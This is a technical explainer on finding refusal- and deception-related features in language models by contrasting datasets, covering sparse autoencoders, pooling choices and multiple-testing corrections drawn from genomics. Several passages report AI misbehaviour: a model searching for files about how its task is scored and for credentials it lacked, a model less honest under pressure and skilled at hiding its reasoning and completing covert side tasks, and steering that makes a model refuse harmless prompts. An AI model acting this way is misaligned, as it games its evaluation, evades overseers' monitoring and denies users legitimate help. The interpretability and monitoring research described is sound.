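# Finding Behavior-Relevant Features in Language Models by Contrasting Datasets

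## What it means to contrast two datasets

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers for each token. Interpretability researchers try to find which of those numbers are associated with a given behavior, such as refusing a request or deceiving a user. They usually collect texts in which the model shows the behavior and texts in which it does not, run the model on both, and rank its features, the individual numbers read from its internals, by how much their values differ between the two sets. Because there are tens of thousands of features to rank, and sometimes millions, this resembles a search for the genes that differ between patients and healthy people, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

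### Activations and directions

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and its values at a particular layer and token the activations.

A single entry in that vector tends to respond to several unrelated things, so it makes a poor feature. Most work in the field assumes instead that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cheapest way to find a direction is the difference of means:

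$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average activation at a chosen layer over the texts with the behavior, and $\bar{h}^{-}$ is the average over the texts without it. The feature's value on a new text is the dot product of $v$ with the activations on that text. A high value means that the activations lie further in the direction of the texts with the behavior.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses a simple contrast. For one direction, the researchers told a model to respond like a strategic planner, then told it not to plan or outline. They subtracted the average activations over the second set of responses from the average over the first. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) discards some of the generated responses before subtracting, because otherwise the result is not a meaningful direction. For *Persona Non Grata* (2026),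 researchers wrote 200 pairs of sentences per personality trait, matching the sentences in each pair for length, topic and syntax, and read the activations only at the last token.

Matching the two sets matters because the subtraction keeps every average difference between them, including unwanted ones. If the planner's answers are also longer and have more numbered lists, $v$ is partly a direction for long answers and numbered lists.

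### Sparse autoencoders

A difference of means yields one direction per contrast, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies many directions before anyone chooses a behavior to study. SAEs are motivated by superposition, the conjecture that a model can represent far more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving the concepts directions that are almost at right angles. An SAE is a small separate network meant to recover the directions of individual concepts.

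It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a long list of numbers $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_m$, where $m$ is much larger than the length of $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, with one fixed direction $d_i$ for each entry of the list. Each entry is a latent, $f_i(x)$ is its activation on that token, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimize the average of

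$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes activity in the latents, which pushes most of them to exactly zero on any given token. No term in the objective refers to refusal, deception or any other concept, so people have to work out afterwards what, if anything, a latent means.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is good, but a search through latents cannot find anything the model represents only in the unexplained part. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Most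 researchers use smaller dictionaries. For example, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Alibaba's small Qwen3 models.

Templeton and colleagues compared latents with plain differences of means on a few examples. They could not interpret the difference directions, and adding these directions to the activations usually did not change the model's behavior as expected, even where adding the corresponding latent did. But they computed each difference from only a handful of prompts on each side, and they cautioned that the result might not hold with more data.

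### The screen from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants the latents behind refusal. The screen runs roughly as follows.

1. Collect two datasets, say 500 requests that the model refuses and 500 that it answers.
2. Run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and pass these through the SAE. Every text now has one number per latent per token.
3. Reduce that to one number per latent per text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the maximum across tokens; an average is the other obvious choice.
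4. Score every latent for how much it differs between the two sets. A simple score is the share of refused requests on which the latent fires, minus the share of answered ones. There are many others, and they can disagree.
5. Sort by the score and keep the top of the list. These latents are the candidates.
6. Label them. A common way is to show another language model ten phrases on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not, and ask what the first ten have in common.
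7. Put the labeled candidates to use, either to monitor the model or to steer it.

Templeton and colleagues used an early, informal version of this contrast. The most active latents on a single prompt often represented punctuation, syntax or particular words, so the researchers kept only latents that were active on every prompt in a set. They often also removed latents that fired on "negative" prompts, which lacked the concept. This second filter was nearly essential for images, because some latents fired strongly on many images regardless of content. They mostly used a few prompts at a time, which was enough to find interesting latents but far too few to estimate how often the procedure is wrong.

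By 2026 a frontier lab was using the screen routinely. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated pipeline that built contrastive pairs for a list of concepts, including deception and unsafe behavior, and used the pairs to pick out latents. The company then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any on which a chosen latent's maximum activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent activated while the model searched a file system for files related to how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. The episode shows that the latents can catch such behavior, but we can't tell from it how many similar episodes they missed.

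Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. He and colleagues drew their candidate refusal latents from a single refused request about hacking, chose one for each model, and added its decoder direction at every token but the first. On XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, this raised the refusal rate of the larger of their two models from 68.5% to 95% on unsafe prompts and from 3.2% to 51.6% on safe ones. Both increases fit the stated aim of making the model refuse everything, but the second would be serious damage to anyone who wanted a safety control.

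Two variants change what the researcher compares. One holds the text fixed and contrasts two models, usually before and after some training. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues retrained one SAE on different combinations of model and data to separate the effects of the new model from those of the new data. The other uses a model's latents to describe how two collections of text differ, rather than to study the model itself. Jiang and colleagues passed documents through one "reader" model with a dictionary of 65,536 latents, ranked the latents by difference in frequency, and found, for example, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other frontier models.

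### The correspondence with genomics

A gene-expression study measures how active each of about twenty thousand genes is in tissue from patients and from healthy controls, and ranks the genes by the difference between the two groups. Almost every part of such a study corresponds to one part of a feature screen.

| Gene-expression study | Feature screen |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature |
| Expression level | Activation |
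| Tissue sample | Prompt or transcript |
| Case (a patient) | Text with the behavior |
| Control (a healthy person) | Text without the behavior |
| Processing batch | Origin of the dataset |

If a laboratory processes all its patients' tissue on Monday and all the controls' on Tuesday, any change in the equipment overnight will look like a difference between sickness and health. Geneticists call this a batch effect. A similar problem arises when a researcher takes refused requests from a collection of attack prompts and answered requests from a collection of ordinary instructions. Different people wrote the two sets for different purposes, and the model's activations will reflect those differences too.

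Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, draws the parallel with genetics for the problem of testing thousands of variables at once, and says that interpretability has no principled way to handle it. The parallel has limits. A language model researcher can easily generate thousands of new texts, change one sentence and rerun the model, or remove a feature in the middle of a computation, none of which a geneticist can do with stored tissue. But a latent belongs to one dictionary from one training run, and another dictionary for the same model may have no exact counterpart, whereas two laboratories can study the same gene.

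### Three errors

A feature can reach the top of the ranking by chance. If none of the 32,000 latents in Enkhbayar's hypothetical SAE has anything to do with the behavior, a test with a 5% false positive rate will still pass about 1,600 of them. Many of these will also look plausible, since a labeling model will produce a label for almost any ten phrases.

A feature can also track a confound, some other property that differs between the datasets. More data does not fix this, because the datasets really do differ in that property. Jiang and colleagues had a model answer the same questions in various tones, and for the "imaginative" tone the largest difference was in a latent labeled as groups gathering to share stories in atmospheric settings. Presumably the imaginative answers contained more such scenes, so the comparison found a feature for their content instead of their tone. Anthropic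 had a similar problem with its training transcripts. Some latents had fired only because the model was reading about a concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it, and the company had to remove those clusters before looking for bad behavior.

The remaining error is to assume that a feature associated with a behavior affects it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked latents by a statistical importance score, then ablated them by setting their activations to zero while the model ran. Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example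 after seeing their results, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how often. A feature can also have the opposite effect from the one its association suggests. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active while Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials it lacked, but when Anthropic strongly amplified that latent, the model searched less and refused more.

For most topics these errors waste a researcher's time, but people act on findings about refusal and deception. A developer who steers with a supposed refusal feature may get a model that turns away harmless requests, as the XSTest figures suggest. Errors about deception are worse, because the reason to look inside a model is that its words may be unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It is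 also among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. When written reasoning is less reliable, monitoring depends more on internal features, and the absence of activity in a deception feature is reassuring only if that feature responds when the model itself deceives. When Templeton and colleagues first published such features, they distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A contrast between texts about liars and texts about honest people would mostly pick up knowledge about lies.

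## Turning activations into one score per feature

Running a 200-token conversation through an SAE with 32,000 latents yields 6.4 million activations, almost all of them zero. To rank the latents, a researcher must choose which tokens to include, how to pool each latent's activations into one number per text, and which statistic to compare the two sets of texts with. These choices change which latents rank highest. The researcher must also decide what counts as one observation, and a mistake there can make chance differences look like very strong evidence.

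### Which tokens to read

Using activations from the whole conversation is simplest, but that includes activations on the request. A hacking latent activates on a request for malware whether or not the model refuses. If the refused requests are more often about hacking, the hacking latent will therefore rank highly as a refusal latent.

Features can be scored on the response tokens alone. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), for example, averages each latent's activations over the model's response before ranking the latents. This excludes the request's tokens but not their influence, since the model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. It can also favor latents that track wording rather than the behavior itself. Refusals often open with an apology, so latents for apologies will score well, though they would presumably also activate on an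 apology in a novel.

Another common choice is the last token before the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request, and in a chat model this token is usually a formatting marker that is the same in every conversation, so it can't itself cause differences between the two sets. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used this position to select refusal latents by firing rate. They treat it as the point where the model commits to a response, and note that it leaves out features the model computes earlier, while reading the request. It also misses anything that develops during the reply. If a model begins an honest answer and turns deceptive in the third paragraph, the activations before the first word may show no sign of the deception.

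Prompt formatting also matters. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues) describes preliminary work on classifying prompts about bioweapons, in which SAE latents gave better results when the prompts had the same Human/Assistant tags as the training data for the model and the SAE.

### Pooling across tokens

Write $f_i(x_t)$ for the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. The usual ways to get one number $a_i$ per text are the mean, the maximum, and a record of whether the latent fired at all:

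$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_i(x_t), \qquad a_i = \max_t f_i(x_t), \qquad a_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_t f_i(x_t) > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Averaging a latent's activations over all tokens dilutes brief signals. If a latent fires once at strength 10, its mean is 0.2 in a 50-token text and 0.002 in a 5,000-token text. For example, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some of the test prompts placed such a request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of the requests in short prompts and 99% of those in long prompts.

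Taking the maximum avoids the dilution but causes more false alarms. One of their probes, which kept only the highest-scoring token for each of its 20 scoring directions, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Longer texts give a feature more chances to fire. A latent that fires by accident on one token in 1,000, independently, fires at least once in a text of $T$ tokens with probability $1 - 0.999^T$, which is 5% for 50 tokens and 39% for 500. Refusals are often much shorter than full answers, so maximum pooling over responses could make many unrelated latents look like signs of compliance. Recording only whether a latent fired has the same weakness, and it also counts a weak activation as much as a strong one.

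Researchers can limit the effect of text length. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, used the maximum but cut all their texts into 64-token chunks. Kramár and colleagues got good results from a probe that took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but it differed from the other probes in more than its pooling.

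The maximum also doesn't reflect how often a feature activates in a text. Jiang explained in an online comment that his team chose it for describing documents because they cared about the greatest extent to which a property appears in a text. He added that another rule would be better for telling a single occurrence from many. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE latents to search documents, reports slightly better results from summing the activations, probably because the sum counts repeated weak activations.

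Direct comparisons have not shown that any one pooling rule is clearly best. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules on 17 concepts in three models, using ordinary activations instead of SAE latents. It scored each rule by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. The scores were close, at 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found larger differences in telling true answers from false ones. The last token reached an AUROC of about 0.96, and the maximum scored 0.05 to 0.10 lower. But Sadeghi and Becker fitted their directions to last-token activations and then applied them to every token, which puts the maximum at a disadvantage.

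SAE latents are harder to summarize with a mean because they are zero on most tokens. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that averaging shrank latent values almost to zero, and that at one layer of a Qwen model the mean and the maximum led to different conclusions. In the bioweapons work, the maximum did best on synthetic prompts, while the last token's value did best on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues note that the maximum yields about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, which may let a classifier fit quirks of the synthetic data. Those extra latents also give a screen more chances to pick up accidental differences between the datasets.

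### Comparing the two sets

After pooling, each latent has $n^+$ values $a^+$ from texts with the behavior and $n^-$ values $a^-$ from texts without it. The simplest score is the difference of means, $\bar a^+ - \bar a^-$. It favors latents whose activations are large in general, so many researchers divide it by the typical spread within a group. The result is Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar a^+ - \bar a^-}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n^+-1)(s^+)^2 + (n^--1)(s^-)^2}{n^+ + n^- - 2}$$

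Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the standard deviations of the two groups. The difference in firing rates, $p^+ - p^-$, uses only the share of texts in each group on which the latent fires. AUROC uses only the order of the values. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the definition with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(a^+ > a^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a^+ = a^-)$$

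All of these measure how large a difference is. A significance test asks how easily chance could have produced it. The t-test divides the difference of means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar a^+ - \bar a^-}{\sqrt{(s^+)^2/n^+ + (s^-)^2/n^-}}$$

With $n$ texts in each group, $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, so $t$ and $d$ rank the latents identically, but $t$ also grows with sample size. A trivial difference of $d = 0.1$ gives $t = 1.6$ with 500 texts per group and $t = 7.1$ with 10,000, so a tiny p-value from a large dataset is weak evidence that a latent is useful. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test ranks all the texts by activation, lowest first, and adds up the ranks of the texts with the behavior. Subtracting the smallest possible sum, $n^+(n^++1)/2$, gives $n^+ n^-$ times the AUROC, so the test effectively checks whether the AUROC differs from 0.5.

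As an example, suppose latent A fires on three of ten texts with the behavior, at strengths 8, 10 and 12, and on none of ten texts without it. Its mean difference is $30/10 = 3.0$. The standard deviations are 4.9 and 0, which pool to 3.5, so $d = 0.86$. For the AUROC, the three texts on which A fires score higher than every text without the behavior, and the other seven tie with all of them. Ties get half credit, so the AUROC is $0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65$. Ma and colleagues print the AUROC formula without the half credit. Read literally, their formula would give A 0.30, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though A never fires on texts without the behavior.

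The example also has two other latents, B and C. B fires on every text. Its activation averages about 2 on texts with the behavior and about 1 on texts without it, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group and no overlap between the groups. C fires at strength 1 on eight texts with the behavior and two without it.

| Score | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
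| Difference in firing rates | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.86 | 4.00 | 1.42 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| $t$ | 1.93 | 8.94 | 3.18 |

Each latent ranks first on at least one score. B separates the groups perfectly, but comparing firing rates does not detect this. A has the largest mean difference but ranks last on $d$, AUROC and $t$. A might still be the most useful of the three for a monitor that must almost never raise a false alarm.

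Real rankings can agree more closely than this. Ma and colleagues ranked one SAE's latents by Cohen's $d$, by AUROC and by the ratio of firing rates, and compared the top 100 from each. Any two lists shared 74% to 82% of the latents that appeared on either. Some of this agreement comes from the filters every latent first had to pass, including an AUROC of at least 0.6. A latent that fires on a share $p$ of the behavior texts and never elsewhere has an AUROC of $0.5 + p/2$, so the filter removes any such latent that fires on less than 20% of the behavior texts. Deception takes many forms, so a latent for only one of them could easily fall below that threshold.

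If every text with the behavior has a matched partner without it, the researcher can test the within-pair differences $D_j = a^+_j - a^-_j$. The paired t-test is $t = \bar D/(s_D/\sqrt{n})$. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the sizes of the differences and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For fired-or-not data, only pairs where the latent fires on exactly one text are informative. If the latent fires on the behavior text in 12 of 15 such pairs, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time. Pairing helps because it cancels out whatever the two texts share. If their activations have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 45% of its unpaired value.

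### When most of the values are zero

The t-test's p-value assumes that the difference of means is roughly normally distributed. This is usually a safe assumption with large samples, but if a latent is zero on 99% of texts, its mean depends on its values on the remaining 1%, so the assumption can fail even when there are many texts.

The t-test can make a chance difference look significant when a latent fires on only a few texts. With 500 texts on each side, a latent that fires equally strongly on four behavior texts and on no others gets $t = 2.0$ and a p-value of 0.045. But if the latent had nothing to do with the behavior, each firing would be about equally likely to land on either side, and all four would land on the same side about 12% of the time. The t-test can also miss real differences when one activation is much larger than the rest. If a latent fires on 20 behavior texts and no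 others, at strength 1 on 19 of them and at 50 on the last, the large value inflates the standard deviation so much that $t$ is only 1.4. By chance, all 20 firings would land on the same side less than twice in a million tries.

The rank test handles the second latent well because it treats an activation of 50 as one more high rank. For the first latent, the test's usual normal approximation also gives a p-value of about 0.045. Fisher's exact test on the counts gives the correct p-value of 0.12, as does shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the score each time.

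### What counts as one observation

All of these tests assume independent observations. Two hundred tokens from one prompt are nowhere near independent, because they share a topic, a style and an author. For $n$ independent values with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the mean is $\sigma^2/n$. If the values come in clusters of size $m$, and any two values in a cluster have correlation $r$, the variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$. The data are therefore worth only

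$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent observations. For 100 prompts of 200 tokens with $r = 0.2$, the factor is $1 + 199 \times 0.2 = 40.8$, and the 20,000 tokens are worth about 490 observations. A test that treats the tokens as independent computes a standard error 6.4 times too small. If it compares two such groups at a nominal 5% false positive rate, it will pass about 76% of null features, those with no true association with the behavior.

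Doubling the prompt length to 400 tokens raises the effective sample size only from 490 to 495, while doubling the number of prompts raises it to 980.

Prompts can form clusters too, because researchers often create them by filling in a template ("Write a tutorial on how to ...") or by sampling several answers to one question. If 500 prompts come from ten templates and $r = 0.3$ within a template, they provide about as much information as 32 independent prompts. Sadeghi and Becker use about seven true and false answers per question, and they caution that some of their confidence intervals are too narrow because the calculation assumes the answers are independent.

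### False discoveries in single-cell genomics

Biologists met this problem when they began to measure gene expression in individual cells. A study may have thousands of cells but only a few animals, and cells from the same animal resemble each other. Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, tested 14 methods of finding genes whose expression differs between two conditions. They assembled 18 datasets in which a laboratory had measured the same kind of purified cells both individually and in bulk, and used the bulk results as the standard. The six best methods were the six that add up the cells from each animal or donor into a "pseudobulk" and compare these totals. The methods that compared individual cells, including the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, did poorly.

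The team then ran the six best methods on individual cells, without summing them, and the methods lost their advantage. They also lost it when the team summed random groups of cells instead of the cells of one animal. So summing helped only when the cells in each sum came from the same animal.

In the most worrying test, Squair and colleagues split untreated samples at random into two groups, so there were no real differences to find. Methods that ignored which donor a cell came from still reported hundreds of genes as different. The excess of false positives recurred across 14 datasets, and the falsely reported genes were the ones that varied most between donors or animals. These genes were also enriched for hundreds of recognized biological categories, so a biologist could easily have come up with a plausible explanation for them. In simulations, adding cells made the problem worse, while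 adding animals or donors reduced it.

Finally, the team compared mice with and without spinal cord injuries. The Wilcoxon test on cells and a pseudobulk method identified only four of the same genes. The Wilcoxon test alone identified another 44, and the pseudobulk method alone identified another 12. The team then used a different laboratory technique to check 19 of the genes that only one method had identified, and confirmed three of 13 from the Wilcoxon test and five of six from the pseudobulk method.

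*Kernel-based testing for single-cell differential analysis* argues that bulk data are a biased standard because bulk and pseudobulk methods both detect only differences in the average. This is a fair criticism of the ranking of the 14 methods, but it does not apply to the random splits. Instead of adding up the cells, as pseudobulk does, one can keep them separate and fit a mixed model that estimates the variation between animals. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* found that both approaches reduce false discoveries and that pseudobulk does better overall. *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods* (Murphy and Skene, 2022) corrected and reran an earlier comparison, and also found that pseudobulk did better.

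### Aggregating by prompt or template

In a feature screen, tokens correspond to cells, and prompts or templates correspond to animals, so the same remedy applies. The researcher pools the tokens into one number per prompt, averages the prompts from each template, and runs the test on the template averages. If a template has both refused and answered requests, the researcher can average each kind separately and use a paired test.

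A screen that skips this step will probably produce false candidates that are mostly latents for the subjects of a few prompts. The correlation $r$ differs between latents, and it should be high for those that track a topic or a writing style, because topic and style stay constant within a prompt. The standard errors for these latents will be the most understated, as they were for the genes that varied most between animals. Since these latents are interpretable, a reader of the labels could easily mistake them for findings.

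The same grouping applies when a researcher tests a classifier on held-out data. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* keeps each transcript on one side of every split and resamples whole transcripts to compute uncertainty. Agarwal's results may show what happens without this grouping. For four concepts, including hedging and causation, her average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.41. She describes this as near chance, but with about 700 texts on each side, chance would rarely move an AUROC more than 0.03 from 0.5. She had made the negative texts for these concepts by rewriting the positive ones without the relevant words. Probably some passages were in the training data while their near-identical partners were in the test data, so the classifier gave the partners the wrong label.

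Aggregating reduces statistical power, and regaining it requires more templates. With ten templates on each side, even a latent that separates the two groups perfectly has a Wilcoxon p-value of about 0.00001. That would be convincing for a single latent chosen in advance, but among 32,000 null latents, chance would produce a separation that good about once in every three screens.

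## How many features pass by chance

At the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, about 3,277 latents in a dictionary of 65,536 will pass even if none of them is related to the behavior.

Usually a few features are related to the behavior, so the candidates include both real differences and false positives. Suppose a screen tests 10,000 features, 100 of which really differ between the two sets of texts, and finds 95 of these at the 0.05 cutoff. It also passes 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so 495 of its 590 candidates (84%) are false positives. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses almost the same numbers to explain why a screen of SAE latents needs a correction.

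With a stricter cutoff of 0.001, the screen might still find 80 of the real features but would pass only about 10 nulls, so the false share would fall to 11%. However, the right cutoff depends on how many features are real, which nobody knows in advance. If only 10 of the 10,000 were real and the screen found eight of them, the same cutoff would still pass about 10 nulls, so more than half the list would be false.

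### Bonferroni's correction

Bonferroni's correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false discovery below $\alpha$ among $m$ features, the researcher accepts only those with

$$p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $m = 65{,}536$ latents, the threshold $\alpha/m$ is about 0.00000076. Each null feature passes with probability at most $\alpha/m$, so the chance that at least one passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the features are not independent.

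That threshold also excludes some relevant features, mostly rare latents. With 500 texts on each side, a latent must fire on at least 22 texts, all on the same side, for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below the threshold. A latent for one unusual form of deception may never fire on that many texts.

Researchers can recover some of this loss by not testing latents that have no chance of passing. Carlson drops every latent that never fires in the sample. Researchers can also drop latents that fire on too few texts to pass under any arrangement of the labels. This is legitimate as long as they count firings over both sets together. Dropping latents because they fire equally often on the two sets would use the labels, and the p-values of the remaining latents would no longer be valid.

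### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni limits the chance of selecting even one null feature, which is stricter than most screens need. A researcher who plans to test 100 candidates further can tolerate ten null features among them. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed instead controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of null features among those selected. Their procedure has four steps.

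1. Choose a target rate $q$, such as 0.1.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$.
4. Select the first $k$ features.

For example, a study might test ten features with a target false discovery rate of $q = 0.05$. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.013, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.031, and the other five are above 0.2. The first five thresholds $kq/m$ are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is below its threshold and no later one is, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects the first four features. This includes the second, even though its p-value of 0.013 is above its threshold of 0.010. Bonferroni would select only the first.

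To see why the rule works, let the cutoff be $t$. At most $mt$ null features should pass by chance. If $k$ features pass in total, the false share is at most about $mt/k$, which is below $q$ when $t$ is below $kq/m$. The cutoff therefore adapts to the data, so a screen with many strong features can use a looser one.

The table continues the example of 10,000 features. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the test statistics of the 100 real features follow a normal distribution that fits the first two rows.

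| Cutoff | Real features found | False discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 0.001 | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, $q = 0.1$ (about 0.0009) | 79 | 9 | 10% |
| Bonferroni (0.000005) | 53 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

An FDR of 10% is an average over the whole list, and features near the bottom are much more likely to be null than those near the top. In this example, a feature that only just makes the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff has about a 65% chance of being null. A 10% FDR therefore doesn't mean that an interesting-looking feature near the bottom of the list is 90% likely to be real.

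### Estimating the share of nulls

The Benjamini-Hochberg calculation treats all $m$ features as potentially null. If a third of them are real, it overestimates the false discoveries by half. *Statistical significance for genomewide studies* (Storey and Tibshirani, 2003) shows how to estimate the share of nulls, $\pi_0$, from the p-values.

The p-values of null features spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real features pile up near 0. Nearly everything in the upper half of the histogram should therefore be null. Counting the p-values above some point $\lambda$ and scaling up gives

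$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\#\{p_i > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}$$

Storey and Tibshirani applied this to 3,170 genes measured in two kinds of hereditary breast tumor, seven samples of one and eight of the other. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they estimated that 67% of the genes were null and that at least a third therefore differed between the tumor types. The original study of these tumors had used a strict p-value cutoff and concluded that 9 to 11 genes differed.

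Multiplying the expected number of false discoveries by $\hat\pi_0$ makes the procedure less conservative. At an FDR of 5%, it found 160 genes where Benjamini-Hochberg found 88. Each gene also gets a q-value, the smallest FDR at which it would make the list. The gene MSH2 ranked eighth with a p-value of 0.00005, so its q-value is roughly $0.67 \times 3{,}170 \times 0.00005 / 8 = 0.013$. This 1.3% is an average over MSH2 and the seven stronger genes, so it is not the chance that MSH2 itself is a false positive.

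It is worth plotting a histogram of the p-values before any correction, because they are probably wrong if its upper half is not flat. A screen that treats tokens as independent observations will produce too many small p-values, even among null features. The estimated share of null features then comes out too low, which lets even more of them pass. SAE latents also push the estimate in the opposite direction. Latents that fire on only three or four texts have only a handful of possible p-values, and many of these latents get a p-value of 1.

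### Correlated latents

Latents from one dictionary are correlated. Several may fire on the same phrase, and a latent for hospitals tends to fire on the same texts as one for nurses. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false passes, but it makes the actual number much less predictable. With 65,536 independent null latents and a 0.05 cutoff, the count has a mean of 3,277 and a standard deviation of 56. If the latents came in groups of 100 that always fired together, the standard deviation would be about 560.

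The FDR is an average over many studies, but a researcher runs only one screen. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) notes that Benjamini-Hochberg usually keeps the FDR below its target under correlation, although the proof covers only independence and some kinds of dependence. Even so, the share of false discoveries can vary a lot from study to study. A procedure with a 10% target might select nothing in most studies and a long list of correlated nulls in the rest, and still meet the target on average.

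Redundant latents also make the FDR harder to interpret. Carlson screened emails that professionals had written with or without help from ChatGPT and found 128 latents that differed, allowing for up to four false ones. Three of the latents with the largest differences responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well." Suppose that a single real difference sets off 90 latents. At a 10% FDR, the list could also include ten null latents. Only 10% of the latents on the list would then be false, but if the 90 count as one finding, ten of the eleven findings would be false. Geneticists have the same problem with neighboring variants on a chromosome. Grouping similar latents before testing is a sensible precaution.

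### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids most assumptions about the distribution of the scores. The researcher shuffles the labels "refused" and "answered" among the texts, recomputes every latent's score, and repeats this many times. The recomputed scores show what the screen produces when the labels carry no information.

The researcher has to shuffle labels across whole observations, so all tokens of a prompt must keep the same label. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should shuffle whole templates. With matched pairs, the researcher instead flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. Tokens within a prompt are similar, so shuffling their labels individually would make the null scores far too small. Storey and Tibshirani shuffled whole tumor samples for this reason, which kept all the genes of a sample together.

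One thousand shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.001, so reaching Bonferroni's threshold separately for each of 65,536 latents would take at least 1.3 million shuffles. One way to need fewer is to pool the shuffled statistics of all latents, as Storey and Tibshirani did with genes, where 100 shuffles gave them 317,000 null values. Another is to record only the largest score among all latents in each shuffle and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff. If all the latents are null, the chance that any of them exceeds this cutoff is about 5%. The cutoff accounts for correlations between latents because shuffling preserves them, so 100 latents that always fire together count as one.

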